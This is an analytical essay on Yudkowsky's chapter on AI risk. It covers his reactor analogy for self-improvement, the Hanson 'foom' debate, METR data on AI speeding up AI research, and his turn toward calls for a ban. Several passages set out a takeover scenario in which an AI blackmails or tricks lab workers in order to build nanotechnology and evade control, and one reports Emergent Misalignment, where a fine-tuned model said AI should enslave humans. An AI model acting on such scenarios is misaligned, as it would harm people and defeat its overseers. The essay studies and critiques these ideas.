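Yudkowsky uses a story from physics to answer sceptics who pointed out that AI research had always been slow. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court under a Chicago stadium. The important number was k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

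On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, but after a final pull of twelve inches it kept rising. At k = 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and it had grown about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

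Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to AI. Suppose that each improvement triggers r more on average. Counting the first one, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

With r = 0.9994, the total number of improvements levels off near 1,667. With r = 1.0006, it grows without limit, and the number of new improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. Researchers making slow, steady progress could therefore cross from one case to the other without any sudden change in their work.

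How fast this happens depends on how long a round takes. For every 100 fissions, 242 neutrons come out almost at once, and on average 1.58 more follow about ten seconds later. Yudkowsky explains that the late neutrons stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second, which made the pile controllable. Without them, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

He calls the comparison only "loosely analogous", and it rests on assumptions he doesn't prove. Fermi could measure k and predict when it would pass 1, but nobody had measured anything similar for an AI. The calculation also treats r as constant. The uranium didn't get noticeably harder to split during Fermi's half-hour, but improvements to a program may get harder to find once someone has made the easy ones. If r started at 1.0006 and fell by one millionth each round, the number of new improvements per round would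 peak after 600 rounds, only about 20% above where it started, and then dwindle. Even with r constant, the time needed depends on the length of a round: 1,155 rounds would take 19 minutes if each lasted a second, and more than three years if each lasted a day.

The reactor example shows that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that AI will behave this way. Yudkowsky later treated part of this question as unsettled. According to the summary in *New report*, his 2013 report on the economics of an intelligence explosion discusses the "great open uncertainty" about the minimum conditions for starting one.

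Yudkowsky gives other reasons to expect a jump in intelligence. One is that a jump has already happened in human evolution. Human ancestors evolved under fairly steady pressure, and the human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers. But he also says brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, so accumulated knowledge must account for much of the rise. Another reason is that an AI might gain a great deal of hardware at once, from investors or by taking over computers on the internet.

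If a jump is possible, programmers can't count on monitoring the AI, rewriting it against its will or keeping control of a button that rewards it. "The indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt you," Yudkowsky writes. He recommends planning for very large jumps partly because he considers them probable and partly because he thinks assuming them is the cautious choice.

### A week to nanotechnology

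The fastest human neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and nerve signals travel at no more than 150 metres per second. Yudkowsky argues that physics would allow a brain to run a million times as fast. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would have good reason to look for a way to act on the world faster than human hands allow, though it might seem harmless while it still depended on them.

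Yudkowsky imagines one way an AI could gain molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things from individual atoms. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design DNA for proteins with particular functions. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. All of this might take a week.

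Yudkowsky says he invented this scenario, and he reminds readers of the conjunction fallacy. His main claim is that a mind with thousands of years to think would find another route if this one failed. This claim is plausible but hard to test, and he doesn't show that thought alone could replace the trial and error that laboratory work usually needs.

An AI with nanotechnology would not need robot armies. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It would neither hate people nor love them, Yudkowsky writes, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". To avoid the cheesecake fallacy he describes, he also needs the premise that most of the goals an AI might end up with would give it a use for that much matter. The goal of making smiley faces clearly would, but the goal of winning a single game of chess might not, and he doesn't argue the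 general case.

### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects, and he dismisses these as unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. This can work, but it takes decades. A local strategy needs only one group with enough money, talent and determination. He says raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

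Which of these strategies could work for AI depends on how powerful a single AI can become, which people can't choose. The majoritarian strategy makes sense if the first AI can't do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones. Laws could then require researchers to report how they made their AIs safe. An easy local strategy would be enough if even one Friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones. In the worst case, a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more. Only unanimous restraint would help then, and Yudkowsky says we would be doomed.

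Yudkowsky thought a first-mover effect was more likely, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross a key threshold of intelligence. An unFriendly AI in that position can wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one can prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm. The winner might need only a short lead. In one of his examples, an AI gets nanotechnology six hours before its rival and can use the time to shut the rival down. He concluded that the first AI must be Friendly, which would require one group to succeed once, on the first attempt, before anyone less careful finished.

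Yudkowsky admits that he can't calculate the chance of a sharp jump, though he considers it more likely than not. He defends preparing for one by comparing it to building a bridge for trucks, which cars can also cross, whereas a bridge built for cars may not hold a truck. If no jump came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy of making most AIs Friendly. This argument works for technical research, which would be useful either way. It works less well for politics, because by his own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades, and people who waited to see whether there was a jump might start too late.

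### Positive and negative

Yudkowsky did not want humanity to give up on AI. He argued that to last another million years, people would have to bring every existential risk down almost to zero, and that human institutions had never been that competent. A Friendly AI might reduce the risks for them. With nanotechnology, it could also eliminate disease in general, not just cancer. He explained that he put "positive and negative" in the title because people who underestimate AI may overlook their best hope of survival as well as the danger. He added that "matters would be simple" if AI were purely a liability.

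Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before other dangerous technologies so that it could help with them. He thought faster computers would not help, because they let people build an AI with less understanding and do nothing to make it Friendly. He also doubted, though not with strong confidence, that enhanced humans would arrive first. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft from scratch.

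Very few people were working on AI safety. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the first recorded use of the term "artificial intelligence", covers language, creativity and self-improvement but not safety. Fifty years later, Yudkowsky found hardly any researchers who saw safety as part of building AI, although he credits Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook as an exception. He suspected that researchers were embarrassed by decades of broken promises and avoided talking about human-level AI, and that anyone who worked on Friendly AI seemed to be boasting of a machine powerful enough to need it.

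Yudkowsky also worried about the popular AI methods. Users can't see how a neural network reaches its decisions, and programs produced by simulated evolution may also do things nobody asked for. He thought these methods were unsuited to building Friendly AI, which he believed had to keep exactly the same goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. In his "nightmare scenario", powerful and publicly available techniques can produce an AI but can't make it Friendly unless researchers redo thirty years of work.

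Yudkowsky wanted more funding, but not too much at once. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant. He preferred multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had become interested before there was money in the field.

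## Reception and later record, 2008 to 2026

Academic reviewers had little to say about either chapter. Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, gave each one a single sentence in his review of the book for *Risk Analysis* (Baum 2009). He described the first as a review of the psychology of bias, and wrote of the second that AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy us or protect us from all the other catastrophes. He didn't evaluate either argument, but he was glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional research support. He also regretted that the book had nothing on techniques for assessing expert opinion. Yudkowsky's Substance P example shows how one such technique goes wrong, but it doesn't explain how to use the technique well.

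*Natural Hazards Observer* summed up Bostrom and Cirkovic's whole volume as "risk assessment meets science fiction", and the publisher quotes the line in its description of the book.

Peter McCluskey, one of the people Yudkowsky had thanked for comments on the draft, reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor (*Book review*, 2008). He thought the AI chapter was probably the most important in the book, because few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it describes. He found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but pointed out that the argument requires only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on that speed.

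### Who cited the AI chapter

Yudkowsky's ideas became much easier to cite once Oxford University Press published them. A chapter has editors, page numbers and a fixed text, and the website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book quotes *Nature* as calling the volume "a mine of peer-reviewed information". Yudkowsky had published most of his earlier work on web pages and mailing lists, where nobody had reviewed it and he could later disown it, as he did with *Creating Friendly AI*.

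The most prominent outside citation is in the third edition (2010) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. It cites the AI chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig treat this as a problem of finding checks and balances that keep a changing system friendly. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about checks because he thought a superintelligence could get around them.

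Other citations came from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked there, cite the chapter in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) first came out as a report from the institute, by then called MIRI, although Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville. The survey covers Friendly AI as one of many proposals, alongside regulation and physical confinement.

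Bostrom took more from the chapter than any of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reproduces the scenario in which an AI orders DNA by post and uses it to develop nanotechnology. He also adapts Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice. Bostrom was not a colleague of Yudkowsky's, but he was not really an outsider either, since he had co-edited the 2008 book.

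In January 2006 Yudkowsky found no major works to cite on his subject. By 2023 there was enough work on it for John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone to write a history. It appeared in *The Era of Global Risk*, and its title includes "From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline".

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson read the draft in 2006 and questioned the idea of a sudden, isolated jump. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in alternating posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for.

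Hanson argued from economic history. He saw only a few great accelerations in the human past, notably farming and industry, and no single town or factory took over the world in either. Other people copied the new methods, bought the products or traded with those who had them. He accepted that thinking machines might make the world economy grow far faster, but he expected the growth to be spread widely. He also thought that intelligence consists largely of many useful pieces of knowledge. If so, teams that share their work should outpace a team that keeps to itself.

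Yudkowsky replied that the earlier accelerations were poor guides because the human brain had stayed the same during them, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the thing that makes the discoveries. He also thought that intelligence depends mainly on architecture, and that architecture depends on a few deep insights, so the first team to have them might pull ahead.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky reluctantly listed his positions without defending them. He expected an AI to reach a point where its improvements would set off further improvements and carry it close to the limits of its hardware, an event the two men called "foom". He thought this would probably be fast by human standards, but said his core argument did not need it to take only a week. A foom that took two years would also fit it. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two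 years. This allowance for a slower foom is close to McCluskey's reading of the chapter and makes Yudkowsky's position harder to refute.

Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's goals, a problem that no security system really solves.

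They also disagreed about what goals the AI should have, a question the chapter leaves open. Yudkowsky wanted it to work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection and adopt whatever had the most coherent support, rather than take on its programmers' own values. Hanson said this was still one person's choice of values, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares instead of seizing it. The comparison helps with the charge of selfishness, but Hanson was also asking who gets to divide the pie.

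A commenter called Tim predicted something less dramatic than either man did. He expected machines to gradually take over the work of improving machines, with a long period of partial automation before anyone could remove humans from the process. He argued that a program that learns to optimize one kind of loop can improve all its code once, but then gains nothing more from it. Yudkowsky answered that he had made the point about loops himself, in a discussion of compilers that optimize their own code.

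Yudkowsky claimed some support in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. He took this as evidence that a fairly simple architecture could replace a large store of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is too narrow a problem to show much about how complex a general intelligence has to be.

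### Jumps and the pace of progress

The chapter's best historical evidence for a jump was the rise of humans from apes with only modestly smaller brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticized this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once it happened to become useful. Because AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, he thought they should get weaker versions first. He expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in a single year.

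Progress since then has been fast and fairly smooth. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had trained several models with much more computing power than before.

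Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had gone from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to tasks of up to 27 hours, nearly five doublings in twenty months. METR had added harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones, but the trend is clearly speeding up.

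Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

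Whether AI is speeding up the work of improving AI matters more to Yudkowsky's argument than the length of the tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with access to internal data and about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

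Doubling the pace probably took much more than double the research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computers. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

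rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power fixed, progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times, because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

So a roughly tenfold gain in labour has produced a twofold gain in progress. This supports Hanson's 2006 objection that an AI's code is only one part of the system that improves it. But a damped feedback loop can still run away, as Yudkowsky's reactor example shows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether that is happening. He breaks the loop into three steps: better AI does more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than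 he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. He calls the assessment moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion and says it "could still go either way".

Cotra is more alarmed. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

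Nobody can yet precisely measure AI's equivalent of Fermi's k, and people with access to the same data disagree about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have an even worse view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in the pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models shows a continuing acceleration. An apparent jump may therefore reflect steady progress in models the public has not seen.

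The evidence on whether a jump would be local partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all using AI in their own research, which looks more like Hanson's picture than a lone project. But Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers", so its ideas do not spread as freely as Hanson expected. The gradual progress so far counts against Yudkowsky's more dramatic scenarios, but it does not refute his argument, because by his account two years would be fast enough.

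### What networks learn

Yudkowsky's warning that a network may learn something other than what its trainers intended now has better support than the story of the tanks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

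The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code, but in these examples the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the hostility, so the code itself was not the cause. The original examples fitted both a narrow rule about programming and a broad one about being harmful, and the first model had learned some of the broad one.

This is the mechanism Yudkowsky described, but the outcome was less frightening. The bad behaviour appeared in a model too weak to do much with it, and the researchers found it by asking the model questions. In his smiley-face scenario, the fault stays hidden until the AI is too powerful to correct. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, since these examples were deliberately bad.

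### Hardware and understanding

Yudkowsky was right that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding of it. The leading models of 2026 are neural networks that learned most of their abilities from enormous amounts of data, using vast numbers of chips. Their makers did not write down how to translate a poem or fix a bug. Betley and colleagues could not fully explain why their own model had begun to give hostile answers.

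In the same chapter, however, Yudkowsky scorns the hopes that earlier researchers had placed in neural networks. Those researchers did promise too much for the machines they had. But if computing power can substitute for understanding, as Yudkowsky himself argued, a method that fails on a weak computer may work on a strong one. He did not apply this point to neural networks. He was further off in his debate with Hanson, where he expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human and to have a small group of programmers as its first teachers.

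Better algorithms contribute a good deal alongside brute force, as Cotra assumes in her arithmetic, and finding them takes skill. But Yudkowsky was worried about the goals of the network an algorithm produces, and researchers can discover that the algorithm works without learning what those goals are.

### From winning the race to stopping it

In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a small, careful group to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unFriendly one. He had little faith in restricting supercomputers, and he ruled out any strategy that needed everyone to cooperate.

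He has since come to support the strategy he dismissed. In an article for *Time* in March 2023, he called for governments to shut down the large computing clusters that train AI, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggest that nobody should be allowed to operate more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

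The change came partly because he no longer believes that anyone is close to knowing how to make a powerful AI safe. The local strategy depended on somebody knowing this before others could make a powerful AI at all. His point about hardware also supports the change, because if more chips can make up for a lack of understanding, limiting chips is an obvious way to gain time. Such limits are easier to imagine now than in 2008, since training a leading model takes a huge building full of specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

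Yudkowsky answers the old objection that one defector ruins a unanimous strategy with the threat of force. If the major powers agree and are prepared to act against the rest, they don't need everyone's consent. They still need one another's, and he estimated in the chapter that this sort of agreement takes decades.

A limit on chips would also weaken over time. If better algorithms made each chip three times as productive every year, then after four years eight chips could do the work that took 648 at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware, but inspecting what people are thinking about is much harder than counting their chips.
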